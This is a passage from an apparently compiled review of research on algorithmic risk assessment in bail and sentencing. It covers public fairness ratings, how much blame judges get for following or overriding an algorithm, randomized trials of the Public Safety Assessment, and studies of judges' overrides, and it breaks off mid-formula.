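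The conclusion fits the sentencing story better. In that story, Black participants gave 3.49 to the judge who relied on AI, compared with 3.21 from White and 3.09 from Hispanic participants. But Black participants gave only 3.32 to the judge who used both expertise and AI, which is hard to explain if they wanted AI to limit the judge's discretion. Averaged over all versions, Black participants rated judges as slightly fairer than the other groups did, although this average includes judges who used no AI. The higher average may mean that Black participants in this sample viewed judges more favourably, which would be surprising given the Pew survey.

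Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found higher fairness ratings among Black participants too, across all four procedures taken together. Black participants also expected the algorithm alone to be more accurate than other participants did (5.34 against 4.68). They had signed up for paid online tasks, and people who do so may be more comfortable with computers than most Americans. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats, again across all procedures, so the political difference may have more to do with trust in authorities than with the human reviewer.

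The evidence that a human reviewer reassures Black liberals less than others rests mainly on the 2026 experiments, which are much larger than the other studies and compare the reviewer directly with an AI judge. The reasons for this difference are still conjecture, but a court should not assume that a result for the average American holds for every group.

### Does the result support the worry about human-washing?

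Chen and colleagues warn of a risk of human-washing: because people's views of fairness depend little on how carefully a judge reviews the algorithm's advice, a glance from a judge could lead them to approve of a flawed algorithm.

The argument also depends on a brief review correcting few of the algorithm's mistakes, which no opinion survey can establish. A judge who spends one minute on Weller's file might spot the hospital letter if it is on top, and a judge could spend an hour on the file, read the letter and still defer to the score.

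The warning about human-washing also assumes that people would stay satisfied if they knew about the algorithm's flaw. The experiments varied who decided and how carefully the judge reviewed the case. To test human-washing directly, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the algorithm. Some participants could read that the tool cannot distinguish a defendant who skipped a hearing from one who missed it because they were in hospital, while others read that it can. If people demanded a thorough review only for the worse tool, the public would be a better safeguard than the warning implies. If they accepted a cursory review in both cases, there would be much more reason for concern.

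Participants who read about a brief review knew that it was brief and still found the procedure fair. In one respect, this is more troubling than the deception that the term "human-washing" suggests, in which a court hides how little its judges do. If the public reacts in the same way, requiring courts to publish how long judges spend on each case would not be enough to put pressure on the courts. Disclosing how far the judge relied on the tool might be more useful, since participants in the study by Fine and colleagues gave lower ratings to a judge who relied on it fully.

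The participants' approval may have been reasonable. They may value having a person who can refuse the recommendation and who must give a defendant reasons when asked, and even a hasty judge meets that description. On this view, a brief review adds something that an AI judge lacks, even if it changes few decisions. One objection is that the duty to give reasons means little if the judge looked only at the score and has no other reason to give. An experiment could show participants a judge citing only the score before they rate the procedure. If their ratings then dropped, the earlier approval would have depended on an assumption about what the judge knew.

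### Ratings by onlookers and the experience of defendants

Participants in these experiments all read about someone else's case or about a procedure in general. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tried to reduce this distance by asking participants whether they would want the procedure if it concerned them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers followed the same pattern. But participants were still only imagining a police search or a refugee's interview, and were not at risk of either.

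People whose own interests are at stake may react differently. In Locci and Massoni's punishment game, people who had received a penalty mostly found it equally fair whether it came from a human or a computer, so there was little difference for a human reviewer to reduce. Yurrita et al. (2025) note that it is unclear how people subject to a decision see combinations of humans and algorithms.

Defendants also have different information from survey participants. Researchers tell participants how thorough the review was, whereas Weller would have to infer it from a few minutes in the courtroom. He might think the judge studied his file overnight. But he knows what is in the letter, and he will notice if the judge never mentions it. A participant who reads that a judge reviewed the case briefly cannot see what the judge missed, so they may forgive a review that Weller would find insulting.

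Black Americans make up a larger share of defendants than of the general public because of the racial disparities in arrests and imprisonment that Fine and colleagues point to. If a human reviewer reassures Black liberals least, an average over all Americans will overstate how much the reviewer reassures defendants.

The difference matters for bail because perceived fairness can affect whether people obey the law, and a released defendant has to obey an order to return to court. Onlookers' approval may help a court keep its public support or its budget, but whether Weller returns for his next hearing may depend on what he thought of the last one. To test this, researchers would have to question defendants after real hearings and track whether they return on their court dates.

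## Experiments on blame for a judge who follows or rejects an algorithm

Participants in the fairness experiments never learned what the defendant did after the judge's decision. A judge who releases someone also has to consider how people will react if that person later kills somebody. Ozer and colleagues tested Surden's argument that following an algorithm's advice protects the judge from blame in such a case, while rejecting it increases that blame.

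### A fatal crash after probation

In their story, a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison, and the defendant later drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Unlike bail decisions, sentencing comes after a conviction, but in both cases the judge has to decide whether someone is too dangerous to release.

The judge made the same mistake of choosing probation in all seven versions of the story. In one version, the judge decided without advice. In the other six, the judge first heard from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The judge followed their advice when they recommended probation and rejected it when they recommended prison.

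The researchers combined two samples that matched the American population, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10, a range of nine points. On average, they blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than a judge who had decided without advice, by 9% of that range. They blamed a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice 6% more. On the original scale, these differences are:

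0.09 × 9 = 0.81 points and 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 points

Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. The researchers had expected advice from both the algorithm and the officer to protect the judge most, but participants blamed a judge who followed both 0.48 points more than one who decided alone. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge.

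These effects are small (0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations), and they did not change how likely participants were to vote for the judge in an election. The comparison with the unaided judge is also the weakest part of the experiment, because the versions with advice contained extra text describing the algorithm as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice experts. Any mention of a recommendation may have made participants think harder about what the judge could have done differently, which would explain why blame rose by a similar amount whoever gave the advice.

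This problem does not affect the comparison between following and rejecting the algorithm, since both versions mention it. If Surden is right about the public, the judge who rejected a correct warning should get more blame. Participants gave that judge about 3% of the scale less. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. If about 346 people read each version with advice, which is what the random assignment should have produced, the margin of error is:

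1.96 × 0.32 × √(2 / 346) = 0.05

The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an extra penalty of more than about 0.2 points out of 10 for rejecting the advice.

The result may depend on the defendant. A repeat drunk driver is obviously dangerous, so the algorithm's warning added little to what the judge already knew. In a less obvious case such as Weller's, the score might have more effect on how people judge a mistaken release.

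### Blame for giving up one's own judgment

To find out why following the algorithm had not reduced blame for the judge, Ozer and colleagues ran a second study with 1,423 people. They kept only the unaided judge, the judge who followed the algorithm and the judge who rejected its advice. This time, average blame did not differ significantly between the three, although it was again slightly higher for the two judges who received advice.

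The researchers also asked participants how much the decision reflected the judge's own evaluation rather than the algorithm's, and how much it should have. Participants who read about the judge who followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. In the comments, participants often stressed that judging was the judge's job, and one wrote that judges "hold the office".

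The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but there was little extra blame to account for. The part that the belief explains is 0.017 on the scale from 0 to 1, which implies a total effect of:

0.017 / 0.66 = 0.026, or 0.026 × 9 = 0.23 points out of 10

The estimate has other weaknesses. Participants answered these questions after reading about the death, and knowing that the advice was wrong makes it easy to think the judge should have trusted their own judgment. Participants who were already angry with the judge may also have been quicker to accuse the judge of handing over the decision.

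Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* found a similar reaction among mock jurors in a medical case. An AI had flagged a patient's CT scan, and the patient was suing the radiologist. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, than against one who read it both before and after. Reading the scan first shows that the radiologist formed an independent opinion. A judge could similarly write down a provisional decision before looking at the score.

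The second study also found that people disagree about a judge who rejects an algorithm's advice. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed that judge about 33% more than those with the least trust. Trust in experts made almost no difference to how much participants blamed a judge who decided alone. Only a minority of the sample, those with very high trust, blamed the judge more for rejecting the advice than for deciding alone. These participants resemble the critics whom Surden imagines, but many other people seem to think that a judge may reasonably ignore an algorithm.

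### When the decision is biased

Other research has found that people do hold a decision-maker less responsible when AI gave advice. In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in such cases. The reduction was about as large as when a human adviser had contributed. The study's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is a weaker source than the probation experiments.

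The two studies agree that advice from an algorithm affects the decision-maker's responsibility about as much as advice from a human does, but they disagree about whether advice of either kind reduces it. The most likely reason is that the studies involve different kinds of harm. Someone who reads about a biased decision will wonder whether the judge is racist, and an algorithm offers a more innocent explanation. Readers of the probation story don't suspect the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die, so there is no bad motive for the algorithm to explain away. They consider whether the judge took enough care, and following an algorithm can make the judge seem less careful. This fits the Path Model of Blame, which treats intentional acts and accidents differently. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* also builds on the idea that people judge an act by the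 motive they see behind it.

An organisation may not reduce its blame by using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. Respondents held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside. A court system that bought COMPAS might therefore be held less responsible than one that built its own tool, even though both chose to use an algorithm.

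The two studies also asked different questions. Ozer and colleagues asked about blame for a death, whereas MIT IDE reports how responsible participants held the human for a biased decision. People may well think an adviser shares responsibility for a decision and still blame the judge fully for its consequences.

The choice of baseline also matters. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, compared people who worked with an AI to people who worked with another human. In four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that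 human. The researchers attribute this to autonomy, since people think an AI can only do what its instructions allow and therefore see the human as the one who could have acted differently.

None of the bank employees worked alone, so this result is consistent with the finding that AI reduces responsibility compared with having no help. An AI could take some responsibility off a person, but less than a human colleague would. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, where an adviser recommended selfish or generous behaviour, the difference between human and AI advisers was much smaller. On a scale where higher numbers put more of the responsibility on the adviser, participants gave an average of 37.8 when someone had followed a human's selfish advice and 35.7 when the advice came from an AI. When someone had defied generous advice, its source made no detectable difference. A colleague who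 shares the work could plausibly have made the mistake, whereas an adviser leaves the final choice to someone else. A bail judge who receives a score is closer to a person with an adviser.

### Why people hand a moral decision to an AI

These experiments measured how onlookers assign responsibility, but the person making the decision may also want to feel less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this wish in *Trusting machines with morality*, using two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 5,639 participants in total.

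Participants chose between two charitable donations. If they did nothing, $5 would pay for a mosquito net for one child. If they intervened, $7 would pay for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the decision for about one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Participants who handed it over never found out which donation the researchers made.

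In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to a human. The second experiment used broader samples from Germany and the United States, and the corresponding shares were 27.8% and 18.3%. For some participants there, the donation was only hypothetical, which should have made the responsibility easier to bear.

| Donation | Handed the decision to an AI | Handed the decision to a human |
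|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

When the donation was real, people became more willing to hand the decision to an AI and less willing to hand it to a human. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that an AI is especially useful for shedding responsibility. Someone who passes a hard moral choice to an AI can claim to have picked a better method, whereas passing it to a stranger seems like dodging it.

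The reasons participants gave in the first experiment can also be read to mean that the AI attracted more people mainly because more of them expected it to make a better decision. About 400 people could delegate to each kind of decision-maker, so the percentages correspond to 68 people who chose the AI and 27 who chose a human. Thirty people chose the AI because they thought it would make a better decision, but only one person gave that reason for choosing a human. Similar numbers mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility: 13 of the 68 who chose the AI (19%) and 12 of the 27 who chose a human (44%).

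The researchers suspect that this confidence in the AI was partly an excuse. Participants knew nothing about how it worked. In the second experiment, those who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People thus rated the AI slightly higher when they had most to gain from believing in it. Prior attitudes cannot easily explain this difference, because the researchers randomly assigned who faced a real decision.

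People who delegated the decision also felt less responsible for it, by an average of 0.76 points out of 5. The difference was 0.24 points larger for those who chose the AI. However, people who felt little responsibility to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

The participants could escape responsibility more easily than a judge can, because they did not have to sign an order, nobody could criticise them, and they never learned the outcome. The experiments suggest why a judge with forty cases might be tempted to believe a score, but they do not show that the public would accept the score as an excuse. Earlier research on that point is mixed. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine instead of a human, and another in which people rewarded them less for choosing a machine.

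### What remains of the liability shield

Following an algorithm did not reduce the public's blame of a judge for a deadly release, which is probably the mistake judges fear most. Rejecting the algorithm's advice brought no more blame than following it. The idea of a liability shield is therefore wrong about how the public reacts to this mistake, though the shield may still work against an accusation of bias if the MIT IDE result holds up.

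The claim about judges could still be true, because judges act on the blame they expect. They may fear a newspaper or a political opponent more than they fear the average citizen, and a few angry people with great faith in experts could harm a judge's career more than a thousand indifferent people. Jurors may also differ from survey participants. In an earlier version of the radiology case, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. This matches Surden's prediction, although a scan shows a patient's current condition, while a risk score concerns a defendant's future behavior.

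The probation experiments also tested only mistaken releases, because Ozer and colleagues saw no way to show that a detention was mistaken. But a story could include evidence that the judge was wrong, such as another person's confession to the crime. It is still unclear whether a judge who jailed Weller because of his score would be blamed more or less than one who jailed him without seeing it.

A human judge made the decision in every version of the probation story, so the experiments can show how advice affects the judge's share of the blame, but not who or what people would blame if there were no judge.

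### Blame when the AI decides alone

Two studies from 2026, both set in hospitals, included an AI that acted without human approval. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked participants how responsible a hospital was after a patient came to harm. In their first study, with 299 people, the hospital's average responsibility rating was 4.67 when a doctor had acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor had worked with an AI and 5.80 when the AI had acted alone. Participants were also most likely to consider legal action in the last case.

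Their second study, with about 600 people, distinguished three ways a doctor and an AI could work together. In the interactive form, the doctor actively engaged with the AI's recommendations. The other two forms, called autonomous and sequential, were looser.

| Who made the medical decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Doctor and AI, autonomous | 5.68 | 4.64 |
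| Doctor and AI, sequential | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Doctor and AI, interactive | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Only the interactive form lowered the hospital's responsibility to about the level seen with a doctor acting alone. With the looser forms, it was not significantly lower than with the AI alone. The sequential and interactive forms differed by about 2.6 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

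The result contrasts with the fairness experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which even a brief review by a judge closed the gap between human and AI. Their participants did not read about a disaster, which might explain the difference. A court might gain public approval by having its judges glance at the scores, then lose it when a released defendant commits murder and people ask what the judge did. This is speculative, because the studies also differ in setting and in what they measured.

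In the hospital results, participants held the institution behind the AI more responsible when the AI acted alone. This is also evidence against the fear that nobody would seem responsible for an AI's mistake, though it does not prove that the institution deserved the blame.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) used a story in which an AI triage system wrongly classified a patient as low priority, and the patient died. In one version, the system needed a nurse's approval for each decision. In another, it acted by itself and the nurse intervened only when necessary. In the third, no human had control once the hospital had switched it on. In the first experiment, 260 people judged how responsible the AI, the nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board were.

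Participants rated the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in. Removing the nurse's control changed that rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and changed the ratings for the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Presumably participants held the nurse less responsible and the people who had designed and commissioned the system more responsible. The AI's rating stayed almost the same in all three versions, even though it had more freedom to act in some of them.

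A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the hospital had kept the system under meaningful control. Meaningful control required the system to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and at least one person to understand what it could and could not do. When the hospital failed to meet these requirements, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse no less responsible. This is some evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, because participants made no allowance for the nurse having to work with a bad system. Similarly, after a deadly release on bail, people might put more blame on the officials who bought a poor tool without putting any less on the judge who had to use it.

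## Court records and interviews on how closely judges check algorithms

Only evidence from courts can show how much judges check an algorithm's advice, though surveys can measure what people think of a judge who does. Court records contain the algorithm's score and recommendation, the judge's order and, for released defendants, any missed hearing or new arrest. Researchers have used them to study how often judges depart from the advice, whether departing from it improves decisions, and what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. The records don't show what a judge read or thought, so a few researchers have also interviewed judges.

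### Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done

Suppose a court wants to know whether its judges make better bail decisions than COMPAS. It can count how many defendants missed a hearing or committed a crime after the judges released them. But if a judge jailed a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can tell which was right. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") the records contain.

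The records can also be misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a detained defendant will in practice always appear in court. A developer who treated those appearances as evidence of reliability would train the tool to rate the defendants judges distrust most as perfectly reliable.

A simple way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This fails if judges use information that the tool lacks. For example, if two men both have a score of 4, a judge may have jailed the one who threatened a witness, and he may well be the more dangerous. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when they made no assumption about the jailed defendants in their data, the share of judges who did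 worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Researchers can do better by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the advice, or by using the fact that chance often determines whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge. Both methods still require a common standard for the judge and the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges who pass sentence also consider retribution and deterrence, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may reflect those aims instead. Bail is easier to study because the law limits judges mainly to considering whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime.

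### A randomized trial in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the first randomized trial of how a risk assessment tool affects judges' decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard more from the lawyers.

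The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs the defendant nothing. The trial enrolled cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, but the results below cover only the 1,891 cases from the first year, about 40% of the total. The table shows how often the judge and the tool agreed, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

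| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

In the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge overrode the tool in 24.5% of the cases in which the judge saw its advice. They write that the judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure describes cases in which the judge had not seen the advice, so it measures disagreement rather than overrides.

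The judge followed the advice in about 75% of cases, but would have made the same decision as the tool in about 70% anyway. The advice accounts for only the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). How often judges follow an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

The advice also left the number of signature bonds unchanged, at 705 in each group. But the judge agreed with the tool more often, so the advice must have changed which defendants had to pay. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

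### Did the advice make the judge more accurate?

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without paying. The records show only the first kind of mistake.

Random assignment solves this problem. Because the two groups of defendants are alike apart from chance, they should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond or has to pay unnecessarily. If advice raises the share who get the bond and behave well by one point, it must lower the share who pay unnecessarily by one point. The crime counts in Imai and colleagues give these changes when the judge sees the advice:

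Mistaken signature bonds: 202/948 - 211/943 = -1.07 percentage points

Unnecessary cash bail: 494/943 - 503/948 = -0.67 percentage points

The combined difference is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 7 either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, which makes the estimates more precise, and still found no significant improvement for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The interim data are compatible with a small benefit but provide no evidence of a large one.

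The researchers also looked for a better way to use the advice. The best simple rule they found would show the judge the scores only when the defendant had a flag for violence and fairly high scores for both other risks. This rule would reduce the share of mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the scores.

### What if the tool had decided alone?

No group in the trial had cases decided by AI alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had been final. Where the tool would have granted a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, they could not observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. Random assignment narrows this range because some similar defendants in the other group did receive signature bonds.

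An AI judge based on the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the human judge did, for every kind of misconduct the researchers considered. It would not clearly have prevented more misconduct. For violent crime, its overall share of mistaken decisions would have been significantly higher than the judge's.

Someone who cares much more about crime than about unnecessary bail might still prefer the harsher rule, so the researchers varied how much each mistake counts. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge when an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken signature bond. For missed hearings, the minimum was 1.63 times. Below those values the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

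Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. It too demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of how they would decide, although any model would be limited by having only those dozen facts.

### One judge and one tool

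Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the Dane County trial. The standard errors above account for the uncertainty from the limited number of cases, but not for how another judge would have reacted.

Raji and Liu add that the trial's design may have weakened the effect. A judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may ignore them to treat everyone alike, but might use them if every file included one. A judge may also stop responding after too many warnings of high risk, or after learning that the tool was wrong about earlier defendants. Each of these reactions would mean that the advice in one case affects the decision in another, which the standard analysis assumes does not happen. Raji and Liu have not shown that the Dane County judge reacted in any of these ways, but the trial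 cannot rule it out.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a second randomized trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. The trial gives some idea of which findings from Dane County hold elsewhere. The next table shows the percentage of recommendations that differed from the judge's decision, calculated from the counts and percentages in the two trials. The harsher option is cash bail in Dane County, and anything other than release without cash in Utah.

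| Court | Tool recommended the harsher option, judge was more lenient | Tool recommended release without cash, judge was harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, advice hidden | 57% | 15% |
| Dane County, advice shown | 48% | 11% |
| Utah, advice hidden | 15% | 80% |
| Utah, advice shown | 16% | 72% |

The advice raised agreement with the tool by similar amounts in both places, 6.0 percentage points in Utah and 5.6 in Dane County. But the judges differed from the tool in opposite directions. In both trials, the tool recommended the harsher option in just over a third of cases. Without advice, the Dane County judge chose that option in 25% of cases, and the Utah judges in about 82%.

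An AI judge based on the PSA would therefore have been harsher than the human judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, and much more lenient than the human judges in Utah. The Dane County result compares one tool, with one local cut-off, to one fairly lenient judge, so it doesn't show that algorithms are harsh in general.

In the researchers' calculations, whether the advice improved decisions in Utah depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Judges set cash bail less often when they saw the tool's recommendation, so the more harmful one thinks it is, the better the advice looks. The calculations also assume that the researchers could account for everything the judges knew. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges decided from files that the researchers could read.

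### Most judges' overrides made things worse

Angelova and colleagues studied many more judges, in a large mid-Atlantic city whose courts began using a pretrial tool earlier than most. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing.

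A judge may override the algorithm because they accept a different level of risk or because they predict a defendant's behavior differently. A judge who wants to jail fewer people but trusts the tool's ranking would only move the cut-off for release. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The better predictor was the one whose released defendants committed less misconduct.

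This requires estimating how defendants would have behaved if everyone below a given score had been released. The researchers used the fact that judges were assigned to shifts by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show roughly how all low-scoring defendants would behave. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

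An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Among released defendants, the judges' overrides raised the share who missed a hearing or were arrested again by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random (standard error 14 percentage points).

The judges as a group seem to have been jailing many of the wrong people. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, while the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have done so if everyone had gone free. The total number of incidents would still have risen, because more people would have been free to cause them. With 83% of defendants released, the actual number was about:

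0.83 × 15.9 = 13.2 per 100 defendants

Releasing the other 17 would have added about 1.5 incidents, which implies a misconduct rate of around 9% among people the judges considered too risky to release. The 9% figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of more than 11 percentage points, because it depends on the part of the line that the researchers had to extend.

The finding about the judges' overrides is more robust. It changed little when the researchers counted only missed hearings or only new crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It also held when they analyzed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, which makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other aim.

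### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges, about six of the 62, beat the algorithm. The estimates are too imprecise to identify each of them reliably, but their success does not look like luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

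The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their greater accuracy seems to come from how they used facts the tool did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court. They became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

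A high override rate is poor evidence of careful checking. A judge may override the algorithm because they found something relevant in the file, like the hospital letter in Weller's, or because they are still thinking about a murder from the day before. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the more accurate group, but experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. A court would have trouble choosing in advance which judges to trust with an override.

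### Why the studies disagree about full automation

The Dane County trial seems to show that replacing the judge with the tool would make decisions worse, while Angelova and colleagues conclude that automation would substantially reduce misconduct. An earlier simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also favours the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg's team built its own machine learning model and used differences in leniency between randomly assigned judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions. Its simulated release rule could have cut misconduct, mostly missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

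Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants at every risk level instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

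The findings differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with the cut-off that the county had chosen. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off by having the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too low. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released.

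| | Judge | Tool with its own cut-off | Tool with the judge's jailing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants jailed | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Jailed, but would have behaved | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| Released, and misbehaved | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 29 | 34 | 25 |

The tool does worse than the judge in the second column and better in the third, although its scores are the same and only the cut-off changed. The Dane County trial did not test whether the PSA with a higher cut-off would have done better than the judge.

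The quality of the algorithm explains less. Angelova and colleagues tried a machine learning model like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, and it reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the city's simple points system did. The human judges may matter more. In Dane County, the single judge could hear from lawyers before deciding, and may have been unusually good. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges usually decided before the hearing, though a few still beat the algorithm.

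The methods also differ in how much they assume. The best and worst cases in the Dane County analysis rest on little more than the random assignment, but they can fail to settle a question. The extended line in the mid-Atlantic study gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the line being accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a reanalysis of Kleinberg and colleagues' data by Ashesh Rambachan that relaxes some assumptions about what judges want. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in prediction. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions in which those mistakes occurred was clearly an improvement, but letting it make every decision was better or worse depending on how one weighs jail against crime.

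All of these studies simulate an AI judge. No court in them used the algorithm's output as the decision, so they cannot show whether lawyers, police officers or defendants would behave differently if one did.

### A recommendation can change decisions without new information

The PSA printout in Dane County contained both a prediction and a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the two because Kentucky introduced them at different times. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same.

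The law gave judges no new information about any defendant, so it should not have changed their decisions if they use algorithms only to improve their predictions. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50%.

Some of this increase occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk. As a further check, she looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell that these people were low risk without a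 score, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge expects after a mistake. In her model, a judge sets money bail when the expected cost of release is greater than the expected cost of detention:

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

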